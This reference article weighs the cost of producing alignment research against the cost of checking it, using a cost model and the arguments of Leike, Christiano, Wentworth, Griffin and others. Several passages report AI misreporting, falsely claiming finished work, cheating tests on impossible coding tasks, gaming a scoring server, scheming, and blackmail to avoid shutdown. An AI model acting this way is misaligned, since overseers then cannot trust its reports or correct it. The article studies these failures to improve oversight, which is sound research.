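# The relative cost of producing and checking AI work across alignment research

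## What it costs to produce and to check a piece of research

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether a given system does. This young field includes work that resembles mathematics, software engineering, laboratory science and policy analysis, so readers have to judge the quality of its products in quite different ways.

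Six kinds of work cover much of what the field produces. Theory produces definitions and proofs, such as a formal account of when a defender can protect a model against a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches the model to bad behaviour). Research code is the software used to run an experiment, such as a script that trains a small model on flawed data and measures how its answers change. A training method is a procedure for changing how a model behaves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, covers training methods aimed at ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

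A safety evaluation tests an AI system's behaviour or capability, for example by giving a model coding tasks that no honest program can pass and counting how often it cheats. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists, among its examples of alignment research, an analysis of the internal circuits at work when a model reasons backward to a false answer. Governance analysis is the study of what companies and governments should do about AI. It usually produces a paper or memo, such as an estimate of what a duty to report AI incidents would cost and which incidents it would reveal.

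Until recently people did nearly all of this work themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent a total of about 800 hours proposing, running and reporting experiments on a single training problem. This cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, and the agents far outscored two human researchers who had worked on the problem for seven days. Anthropic inferred that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to checking that the experiments can be trusted. There is already some sign of this in the $22 figure, which covers computing and model use but not the hours people spent building the test that told good ideas from bad ones. Anthropic had also picked a problem with one objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

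An AI can produce bad research without deliberately sabotaging it. Carlsmith says this can happen because the output plays to the biases of whoever checks it, because the AI cheats the scoring directly (by getting around the tests on its code, for example), or because people cannot tell what to make of the output. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 blog post, reports from its writer's own experience that AIs oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a more systematic finding from Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. Everything below assumes an AI that makes mistakes and plays to its graders but does not deliberately sabotage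 the work. Sabotage would require stricter checking everywhere, because each check would have to withstand an AI looking for its gaps.

### What makes a result easy or hard to check

The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how hard it is to produce a good result and how hard it is to check a proposed one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this "verification asymmetry" in *Variation in Verification*. In the standard example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can be beyond a computer, but anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. A wide gap favours having AI produce the work and people check it. Researchers disagree about how wide the gap is in alignment, and Carlsmith expects it to depend on whether experiment or formal proof can settle the question.

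The effort needed to check a piece of research depends a lot on whether the task has a recognisable right answer. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, use a scale from the alignment researcher Jan Leike that runs from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the outcome. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy. People spot a bus in a photograph without trouble, though hardly anyone could write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus. Crisp tasks can also take a long time to check. An expert may need weeks to go through a long proof, even though it is either right or wrong.

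The troublesome tasks are the hard-to-supervise ones, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. If reviewers err at random, paying for a second and a third improves the check, because they will catch much of what the first one missed. But ten reviewers who share a blind spot will all miss the same thing, at ten times the cost of one. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves. Another round of peer review among those physicists would probably not have corrected the error, which took an experiment and then a new theory to overturn.

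A single piece of research usually involves several kinds of task. In automated red teaming, for example, one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. Someone has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test setting and how to read each transcript, even though the result looks clear-cut because the bad behaviour either turned up or didn't. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these choices feed into larger judgements about whether the experiment is valid.

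Carlsmith also distinguishes output-focused checking, which judges the work itself, from process-focused checking, which judges the system or procedure that produced it. A physicist can check a string theory textbook by reading the chapters and trying to follow the claims, while a layman can only ask about the professors' reputation and the peer review. Most real checking combines the two, and each relies on the other. In Carlsmith's example, an employer's code review is good enough to catch innocent bugs but would miss bugs that a programmer had hidden on purpose. The review still works if the employer has separate grounds for thinking that this programmer hides nothing.

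Researchers get grounds like these for trusting human colleagues with almost no extra effort, because they have known them for years and know they would not like to lose their reputations. Carlsmith observes that such grounds may be harder to get with AIs. Reviewers then have to rely more on reading the output itself, and they read more slowly because they can take less on trust.

### A small cost model

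A simple model, made up for this reference and using invented inputs, gives a rough sense of how much less effort checking must take than producing before delegation is worthwhile. A person can either do a piece of research alone or ask an AI for it, check the result, and discard it and ask again if it fails. Effort is measured in hours of skilled human time, with any money spent converted into hours.

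- *a* is the AI's production cost for one output
- *v* is the checking cost for one output
- *q* is the share of AI outputs that are good
- *s* is the share of good outputs that the check accepts
- *d* is the share of bad outputs that the check catches
- *L* is the loss from each bad output that the check accepts

A fraction *qs* of all outputs are good and also pass the check, so it takes 1/(*qs*) outputs on average to get one good result accepted. Each output costs *a* + *v*, whatever becomes of it. Meanwhile a fraction (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) of outputs are bad and slip through, at a loss of *L* each. The cost per good result accepted is therefore

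$$\frac{a+v}{qs}+L\,\frac{(1-q)(1-d)}{qs}$$

Suppose a task takes a person 40 hours, and let *a* = 1, *v* = 4, *q* = 0.5, *s* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.9. One good accepted result then takes 2.2 attempts at five hours each, or about 11 hours. The check accepts one bad result for every nine good ones. Per good result, delegation saves 29 hours of work but loses *L*/9 to bad results, so it saves time overall as long as *L* is below about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks.

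If the same check takes 20 hours, the total rises to about 47 hours per good result, and delegation is not worthwhile even if errors do no harm. Making the AI free would reduce that total by only about two hours, so falling prices for AI labour do little to help when work is slow to check.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did nearly the same calculation with figures from actual tasks. OpenAI assembled the tasks from 44 occupations to compare AI models with professionals; they are ordinary office work rather than alignment research. Experts reported that a task took them 404 minutes on average, and other professionals vetted these reports. Reviewing an AI's attempt took 109 minutes, according to software that logged the graders' time. GPT-5 generated its attempts 90 times faster than the experts did the tasks, but reviewers preferred its attempt to the human one only 39%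 of the time. When an expert had to review each attempt and ask again until one was satisfactory, the speedup fell to a factor of 1.39. With the older GPT-4o, whose attempts were preferred one time in eight, the same procedure took more than twice as long as doing the task unaided.

The factors are dated, because those models are well behind today's and "better than the expert's own work" is a stricter standard than "good enough". The ratio of review time to production time, 27%, is more useful, and would put *v* at about 11 hours for a 40-hour task. The calculation also assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. In the notation above, they set *s* and *d* to 1 and drop *L*.

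The table holds *a* = 1 and *q* = 0.5 fixed and varies the check. For the four checks that someone carries out, *s* stays at 0.9.

| Check | *v* (hours) | *d* | Cost if errors are harmless (hours) | Bad results accepted per good one | Delegation pays until *L* reaches (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, accept everything | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 38 |
| Quick look | 1 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.56 | 64 |
| Careful check | 4 | 0.9 | 11 | 0.11 | 260 |
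| Careful check at GDPval's ratio | 10.8 | 0.9 | 26 | 0.11 | 124 |
| Careful but slow check | 20 | 0.9 | 47 | 0.11 | never pays |

The model leaves out the human's own errors, which makes the AI look worse by comparison. If 5% of the results a person produces alone have faults that nobody notices, delegation with the four-hour check is worthwhile until *L* reaches about 530 hours, rather than 260. At 10%, the person's unaided work is exactly as unreliable as the AI work that passes the check, and delegation is worthwhile however large *L* is. This assumes that human and AI errors do equal damage, which Bowkis and colleagues would dispute because they expect the AI's errors to be harder to find later.

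*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, avoids the omission by counting only the errors that AI assistance adds to those people would let through without it. Its "break-even defect cost" is the time saved per task divided by those extra errors, and it plays the same role as the break-even *L*. Lijo calculates it for an experiment that gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. By Lijo's arithmetic, using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if fixing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, which is not much longer than doing the whole task by hand.

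The model also simplifies by treating *q* and *d* as independent, which they probably aren't. Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models check one another's answers to some 4,400 problems with known solutions, and measured the equivalents of *s* and *d*. As the model that produced the answers got stronger, the checkers caught a markedly smaller share of its errors. The checkers were AIs, most of them small by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people reading research. But the direction seems plausible, because a stronger system makes fewer obvious mistakes. If *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the cost before losses drops from 11 hours to 7, but in both cases the check lets through one bad result for every nine good ones.

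### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

The letter *v* combines a fixed checking cost, the time people spend once to build and validate a check, with a per-item checking cost, the time they spend on each use. Suppose a team spends 200 hours checking that a benchmark (a standard test with a score) measures what it should. Spread over 150 results, this adds about 1.3 hours to the cost of checking each one. Spread over two results, it adds 100 hours to each, which is too much for a 40-hour task.

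The Anthropic experiment shows the favourable case. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe putting substantial effort into the datasets before the agents started. They made sure that a model could not solve the problems from memory, and they balanced right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty in the coding set so that difficulty alone did not indicate whether an answer was right. A server could then score any number of submissions with hardly any human time. But the agents still found ways to game the scoring, and Anthropic concluded that people must keep inspecting both the results and the methods.

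Process-focused checking is also mostly a fixed cost. Once people have good grounds to trust a system on some kind of task, they can read less of what it produces. Lijo gives a rule for how much checking this takes. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a given level, one must check roughly three divided by that level outputs and find no errors. For a level of 1%, that means 300 outputs, or 1,200 hours at four hours each, before anyone can skip a check. A firm that handles thousands of similar invoices can do this. A research group that commissions a dozen safety evaluations a year, each unlike the last, will never reach 300, and a new version of the AI probably restarts the count.

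### When a cheap check is expensive

Which of the first three rows of the table takes the fewest hours per good result depends on *L*, the hours lost to each error. Accepting everything takes the fewest when *L* is below about five and a half hours, the quick look when it is between that and 15, and the careful check when it is above 15. At a loss of 100 hours per error, the careful check takes about 22 hours per good result and the quick look takes 60, although the quick look seemed to save three hours on every output. When a quick check misses a serious error, the time is lost later, and often by someone else.

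Lijo tested a version of this on an AI reviewer, which had to check one-page briefs of company figures against the companies' official filings. The instructions counted each figure looked up as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours. When he told the reviewer that the drafts were wrong 3% of the time, though the true rate was 30%, it looked up far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When he told it the true rate, it let none through. By the instructions' count, understating the error rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in errors. This was one small experiment on one model, with time values that Lijo made up, and it did not test human reviewers. But it shows how a falling *v* can look like progress if nobody counts the errors.

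In alignment research, *L* varies enormously. A mislabelled chart wastes an afternoon, while a training method that only seemed to work may take up months of another team's time in follow-up. Nobody has a credible figure for the loss from a faulty safety evaluation that helps to clear a dangerous model for release. Carlsmith contrasts this with research on making AI more capable, where researchers can usually try again after a failed training run; a flaw in the argument that a system is safe may leave no chance to try again. When losses are that large, the second term of the formula is much larger than the first, and the result depends almost entirely on *d*.

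*d* is also the hardest input to measure, because undetected errors don't appear in the record. Researchers can plant known errors in a piece of work and count how many the check finds, as Lijo did. But this may overstate how well the check works, since planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones.

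## The view that judging alignment research is easier than doing it

Some researchers expect checking to take much less effort than producing in almost every field, alignment included. They usually begin with puzzles. Solving a sudoku means trying many numbers against the rules, but checking a finished grid takes a minute or two. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can soon tell whether the site works. (A layperson can see that the photos load but not that the passwords are safe, so a good deal depends on which property one is checking.)

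Wei points out that people can prepare in ways that widen the gap between the effort of producing work and the effort of checking it. A competition mathematics problem takes seconds to mark with an answer key, and nobody has to read a program line by line if there is a good set of tests. This preparation takes more work up front but makes each item easier to check.

His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five conditions make a task easy in this sense:

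- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one solution takes a few seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the outcome of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But he also says a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. Alignment research as a whole fails at least two of the conditions, since experts disagree about what counts as good work and nobody can judge a paper in seconds.

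Wei also says that some tasks take as long to check as to do, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it does people any good would take years. Wei thinks many scientific hypotheses also take much longer to test than to propose.

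### From NP problems to peer review

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team and later moved to Anthropic, has argued that alignment research, too, is easier to judge than to do. His fullest case, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), starts from computer science. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" if given a solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One such problem is whether any combination of true and false values for 100 variables makes a given logical formula true. There are about 10³⁰ combinations to try, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every problem in NP. If they are right, checking is easier than solving for a large class of problems.

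The guarantee only covers "yes" answers, though. One combination that works proves that the formula can be true, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no combination works. In research, it is similarly easier to confirm a flaw than to confirm that there are none. A programmer can confirm a bug once someone points to the line, but no single line can show that a program has no bugs.

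Leike also gives less formal examples from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies spend far less time judging employees' work than employees spend doing it, and he reasons that if these judgments didn't work, promotions and firings would be essentially random. As a counterexample, he notes that nutritional supplements often lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim, and most buyers don't have the laboratory equipment to find out.

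Peer review is the example closest to alignment research. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers each spend about three hours on it. He reports that separate committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting the highest-rated papers.

These figures are striking evidence that reviewing a paper takes far less time than producing one. Twelve hours is 1.2% of 1,000, and at that ratio *v* for the 40-hour task in the cost model would be half an hour, rather than 11 hours at GDPval's ratio. The figures are much weaker evidence that reviews are accurate. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. With 77% agreement, the second committee would reject nearly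 half of the papers that the first accepted. Two committees can also agree because both miss the same problems. Leike acknowledges doubts about whether NeurIPS papers advance science, but says the principle seems to hold at least for the task of writing a paper that gets in.

### The plan that rests on it

Leike described his plan as "a minimal viable product for alignment" in a March 2022 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. People would build an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. The AI would produce most of the research, people would spend their time judging it, and the results would help them align the next, more capable system.

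A year later he told Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that it is "fundamentally easier to evaluate alignment research than it is to do it", though not easy. He wanted AI to take over 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks, which he expected to multiply research output by up to a thousand. People would then have very little time to check each piece of work. If they did nothing but check, and checking took 1.2% of the time needed to do the work by hand, they could get through about 83 times as much work as they do now. If checking took 27% of the time, the figure from GDPval, they could get through less than four times as much.

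The principle that work is easier to judge than to do has exceptions, and Leike (2023) named some in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Encrypting something is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. An audience member noted that digital signatures do fit the principle, since anyone can verify one but producing one without the secret key is very hard. Leike replied that what matters is whether the exceptions include the work people care about, and he claimed that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

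He argues that otherwise nobody could pass on a good alignment idea. Other people would find judging it as hard as coming up with it, so they would each have to wait until they had the same idea independently. This would be bad for human researchers too, but that isn't evidence that checking is easy. People also accept ideas on trust, as Carlsmith's layman does with string theory.

Leike also concedes in writing that work built to deceive may be a lot harder to check than honest work. He leaves open whether reading code is easier than writing it when the reader isn't allowed to run it. If the code might contain a trojan, he thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Honest work can also be hard to check when it can't be tried out. Checking is easier largely because the checker can try something and see what happens, and nobody can do that with a claim about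 AI systems that don't exist yet.

### Christiano's version

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, argued for the same view in an exchange about his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists. He said that in theoretical computer science, one of the fields he had worked in, a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, even in areas that nobody has formalised yet. He also argued that verifying that general relativity explains known phenomena is easier than coming up with the theory, and that telling whether someone has built a good graphics chip is much easier than building one, at least if you can run experiments on the chip.

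Most of these examples come with conditions. A machine-learning paper usually doesn't contain enough information to judge it, so the reader also needs an independent replication or a look at the code. Judging software is easier than writing it if the judge can use the program, gets clear explanations of what the programmer did and why, and has good tests to run. Christiano admitted that the evidence is less objective for philosophy, forecasting and alignment ideas. It still seemed obvious to him that judging is easier in these areas, particularly if each idea must come with a convincing justification. He knew that others had different intuitions and wasn't sure how to engage with them.

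Asking for a justification moves work from the checker to the producer, which is worthwhile when AI labour costs $22 an hour. It helps less if the producer is better at writing convincing justifications than at being right. In reply to that worry, Christiano said he thinks fooling judges is obviously easier than doing good work when they look only briefly. When they look for longer and equally well-informed critics search for flaws, he expects good work to soon become easier than fooling them, though how soon depends on the kind of work. His confidence that the check will be accurate therefore depends on making it longer, which also makes it more expensive.

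John Wentworth disagrees with Christiano. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano's underlying intuition is stronger than the slogan that verification is easier than generation, and that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense.

### Cheap enough and accurate enough

Nearly all of the examples so far are about cost, but delegation also needs a check that catches most of the bad work, which means a high *d* in the cost model. In the strong version of Leike's claim, people can tell every good alignment proposal from every bad one, or at least never accept a bad one. He thinks this is unlikely to be true. He is fairly optimistic about a weaker version, in which people with AI assistants are better at judging proposals than at producing them.

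He worries much less about rejecting good proposals than about accepting bad ones, because computing power can produce more to replace the rejects. This is only partly true when people do the checking. In the cost model's main example, halving *s* from 0.9 to 0.45 doubles the time needed to get a good result from 11 hours to 22, most of it human time. It also doubles the number of bad results accepted for each good one, since every extra attempt could let a bad one through.

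Leike hopes to raise *d* with AI critics. People can often confirm a subtle bug they would never have found themselves when a model points to the line and supplies an input that triggers it. In a 2023 talk, Leike divided tasks into levels. On level one, people can judge the work unaided. On level two, they need an assistant, but they can judge the assistant's own work unaided, and each further level adds another layer of assistance. Level-two alignment research has no flaw that people could confirm if someone pointed it out to them. He would use this approach to deal with the program that has no line to point to, though it relies on the assistant finding every flaw that matters. He said he didn't know how to tell which level a task is on, and so didn't know when to trust the assistant.

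He proposed a randomised trial to test whether assistants help judges find flaws. Each judge sees either a real answer or a copy with a subtle flaw planted in it, and the experimenter compares how many flaws judges find with and without the assistant.

The results so far are mixed. In an early OpenAI experiment on summaries, people who saw a model's critiques found 50% more flaws. Leike called this surprisingly strong for a model that was not superhuman, but he also suspected that the unaided judges hadn't been very careful. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) described a harder test, in which people judged whether a model's code was right without running it or writing tests. Those with an AI critic did better on average, but the difference could have been noise, and Leike considered the result inconclusive. The critic had become much better at finding planted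 bugs, but only the kind it had trained on.

Another experiment in the same talk went better. OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could check. Human judges, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became faster and more accurate as training went on. When OpenAI trained a model only to get the right answer, the judges became less accurate. Developers may therefore be able to widen the gap by training for it, although the checkable model solved far fewer problems than it otherwise could have. The problems were also easy, and the experimenters needed known answers to tell whether the judges were right.

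### Research that takes taste to judge

Alignment research often has no known correct answers to check work against, as Leike has repeatedly acknowledged. In 2022 he wrote that the field largely disagrees about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. He told Filan that even expert alignment researchers might give wrong labels, and that their time is too expensive to collect many labels from them. In 2024 he called the question of what good alignment research is "really difficult", but still claimed that judging such research is easier than doing it.

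By January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, he was more optimistic than he had ever been. Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading. It had also passed the interview in which the team tests applicants' research ideas. Researchers now had scores to improve in several areas of alignment, including the problem in Anthropic's $18,000 experiment. He thought they could write a scoring guide for other areas and refine it until it was hard to cheat. He also expected that people could read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, since alignment research is their own field.

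But he conceded that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for a good part of 2025. Research taste, the sense of which questions and findings are worth pursuing, might become a bottleneck because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably. He suggested three ways round this:

- train models on examples of good taste
- let them try many things, including ones a person with taste would skip, and filter the findings
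- have them replicate the most interesting results many times

With the second of these, researchers need taste to choose among results instead of choosing experiments, and they will have more results to go through. Replication catches flukes, but it usually won't reveal that an experiment measures the wrong thing, because each repeat will be wrong in the same way.

If none of this works, Leike still expects a large gain from automating the engineering, because decisions that need taste take up only a very small part of his team's time. This is a good argument about the work of producing research but a weaker one about checking it, since a decision that takes an afternoon can determine whether months of automated work were worth doing. A reader of the post made a similar objection, that judgement calls come up throughout the research process, so nobody could double-check them all. Leike answered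 that most of them arguably don't matter much, and that for a while people will still be checking the important results.

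## The view that checking is not easier, least of all in alignment

Leike's argument starts from NP, which John Wentworth thinks is a mistake. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is not evidence about problems in general.

His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they finish rather than run forever. Such a program is easy to write, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. A checker can run a program and wait, but one that is still running after a week might stop later or run forever.

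Several readers replied that people who delegate work don't have to judge arbitrary programs, because they see one program at a time and can send back any that is too hard to judge. They can insist on a program without loops, or ask for a proof that it halts and reject any proof they can't follow. One reader offered a better example than the halting problem. Multiplying two large primes takes an instant, but confirming that a number is the product of two primes usually means factoring it. Even then, checking is easy if whoever multiplied the primes supplies them along with the product.

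The reply answers the halting example, but sending work back means rejecting some good outputs. This lowers *s* in the cost model, and in that model's main example delegation is worthwhile only if the check accepts at least a quarter of the good outputs, even when errors do no harm. A team that accepts only what it can easily follow might fall below that. Many websites make a similar trade-off by having users write in a simple formatting language instead of HTML, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML is harmless. Those users lose very little, but alignment researchers may lose more if the results they need come with arguments that are hard to check.

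Wentworth answered that checking gets hard when it has to cover every possible input, or when somebody is looking for cases that will fool the checker. Another reader gave the example of making sure that a plan contains no hidden message, which isn't easy even when you have the plan and there is no message. Many claims in alignment have the same form. For example, "This model never deceives its users" covers every conversation the model could have, and nobody can supply evidence for it that is as easy to check as the two primes.

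Wentworth also distrusts everyday examples such as peer review. He argues that people tend to outsource tasks whose results are easy to check, so those examples come to mind. He thinks reviewing is easier than writing only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing a problem meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. His critic replied that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. Their underlying disagreement is about *L*, the loss from an accepted error, which is far larger for the release of a dangerous model than for an ordinary paper.

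Wentworth is right that NP can't show that alignment research is easy to check, but his halting example doesn't show that it is hard. His critic suggested looking at cases where the truth becomes known even if reviewers can't follow the argument. For example, someone can prove that a program has a security hole by breaking in.

### Tests that are too dangerous to run

Alignment may not have an equivalent of breaking in. Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute argues this in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for his colleagues that mostly collects points others had made. Researchers learn a lot by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting, but the most informative trial is often the most dangerous. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but could kill them, while testing it on cells in a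 dish is safe but may not reveal much about patients.

Researchers who try to make AI more capable can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones. Griffin imagines training an AI to make money, first with a virtual trading account, then with a real one, and finally by raising a company's value by any legal means. Each step brings more financial and legal risk, but even at the last one an irresponsible company could learn something and carry on. Researchers may not be able to tell on paper whether an idea for improving capabilities is good, but they can eventually see whether it raises benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that collecting this kind of feedback is safe, not that building more capable AI is.

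The direct test of an alignment method would be to use it on a system far more capable than people and see whether the system turns on them. If it did, there might be no second attempt. Researchers therefore have to rely on safer proxies, such as how weaker models behave or whether the research looks good to human judges, and Griffin doubts that optimising for looking good is wise. In the cost model, the direct test has a *v* too high to accept, because failing the test is itself the disaster, and the safer proxies have an unknown *d*.

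How much this matters depends on how well findings about current models carry over to superhuman ones, and on how large the jumps between successive models are. Griffin lists both as open disagreements. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* gives some evidence for optimism. Anthropic made fairly simple additions to its training data to deal with "agentic misalignment" (harmful acts by models working on their own, such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown), and the measured rate of such acts fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. But Leike says the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like raising the score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

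One reader of Griffin's note found it reassuring that AI progress has so far been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. Small gaps make each step easier to predict from the last, but they help less if a proxy gets slightly worse at every step and nobody notices until it matters.

Griffin's argument applies to human researchers too, because a person who invents an alignment method also has no safe way to try it on a superhuman system. The argument shows that alignment is hard to check, but not whether handing the research to AI makes checking harder.

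### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues consider an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The current AI does much of the research for this assessment. If the assessment is good enough, people deploy the next system, which then helps to assess its own successor. In this scenario, the AI doing the research isn't scheming, but its work can still contain errors that nobody detects. Human research has such errors too. Physics removed many of its own through repeated experiment, a method that Griffin says alignment mostly can't use safely. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI errors to be worse than human ones.

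Developers train AI on human ratings, so it learns to produce research that looks right to people. Where people judge badly, the errors that remain will be the ones they tend to miss. Current models already misreport their work. GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, though people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers and changed their scores when only the wording of a paper changed. These results show that work can look good without being good, but the reviewers were AIs and the fabricated papers were meant to fool them. Human authors also write to please reviewers, so the argument depends on AI being under more pressure to do so than people are. That is plausible, since training can reward AI for it over far more attempts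 than any person makes in a career.

An AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers don't look for those. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that writes a test for scheming and names the file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models can also pick up on who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test's wording might reveal that it is a test in ways no human reviewer would think to check. But once somebody notices a mistake like the file name, a script can look for it in every later project with almost no extra effort. Unfamiliar mistakes therefore mostly add a fixed amount of checking work, which people may have to repeat with each new model.

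People can't follow some arguments however long they spend reading them, perhaps because the arguments use new concepts, or rules of thumb that an AI learned from more data than anyone could read. Leike expects people to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, so this worry is mainly about later systems. He would leave the alignment of those systems to the automated researcher, and at that point people would have to start accepting results they can't check themselves.

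These problems get worse as the number of papers grows, because more papers contain more errors even at the same error rate, and rushed reviewers will probably catch fewer of them. In Anthropic's $18,000 experiment, people devised the score that the agents tried to raise. If AI begins to devise such scores itself, there is also a risk that a score will have a hidden flaw, which every later study that optimises for it would inherit.

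### How alike the errors are

The fifth reason is that AI systems resemble one another. Copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that training sets), and different models learn from much of the same data, so they may all make the same mistakes. This is the best measured of the five reasons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were more accurate, or had the same developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grew more similar as capability rose, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

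Checking with another company's model may not help much. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme cases. Models from the same family did not make clearly more similar errors than models from different families.

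*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent models, and a thousand would be worth only 1.3. Three people at 0.2 are worth 2.1. The real gap is probably smaller, because the human range comes from earlier research. Also, when a question has a surprising answer, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction, which raises the correlation for people and AI alike.

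Shared errors do less damage when a person can confirm a single model's finding. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The vote discarded correct answers when most models were wrong.

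In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 of them, and all the systems together caught 93. This favours Leike's plan for AI critics, as long as people have time to check every alleged flaw, but Litvak didn't measure how many of those would be false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all made by deleting information from a paper, so there was no faulty line for a critic to point to.

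### Ten papers that share an assumption

Correlation is most dangerous when someone must combine many results into one judgement. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that has written ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. All ten might assume the persona selection model, the theory that training selects one of the many characters a model has absorbed from text. Each paper may be correct within its stated uncertainty, and a careful reviewer could find no mistake in any of them.

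Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose people start out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and that each paper's result is three times as likely if the system isn't scheming as if it is. Ten independent results multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which leaves about a 0.002% chance of scheming. But suppose that, after all ten papers, there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong the papers show nothing either way. The chance of scheming is then

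$$0.1\times 0.5+0.9\times 0.00002\approx 0.05$$

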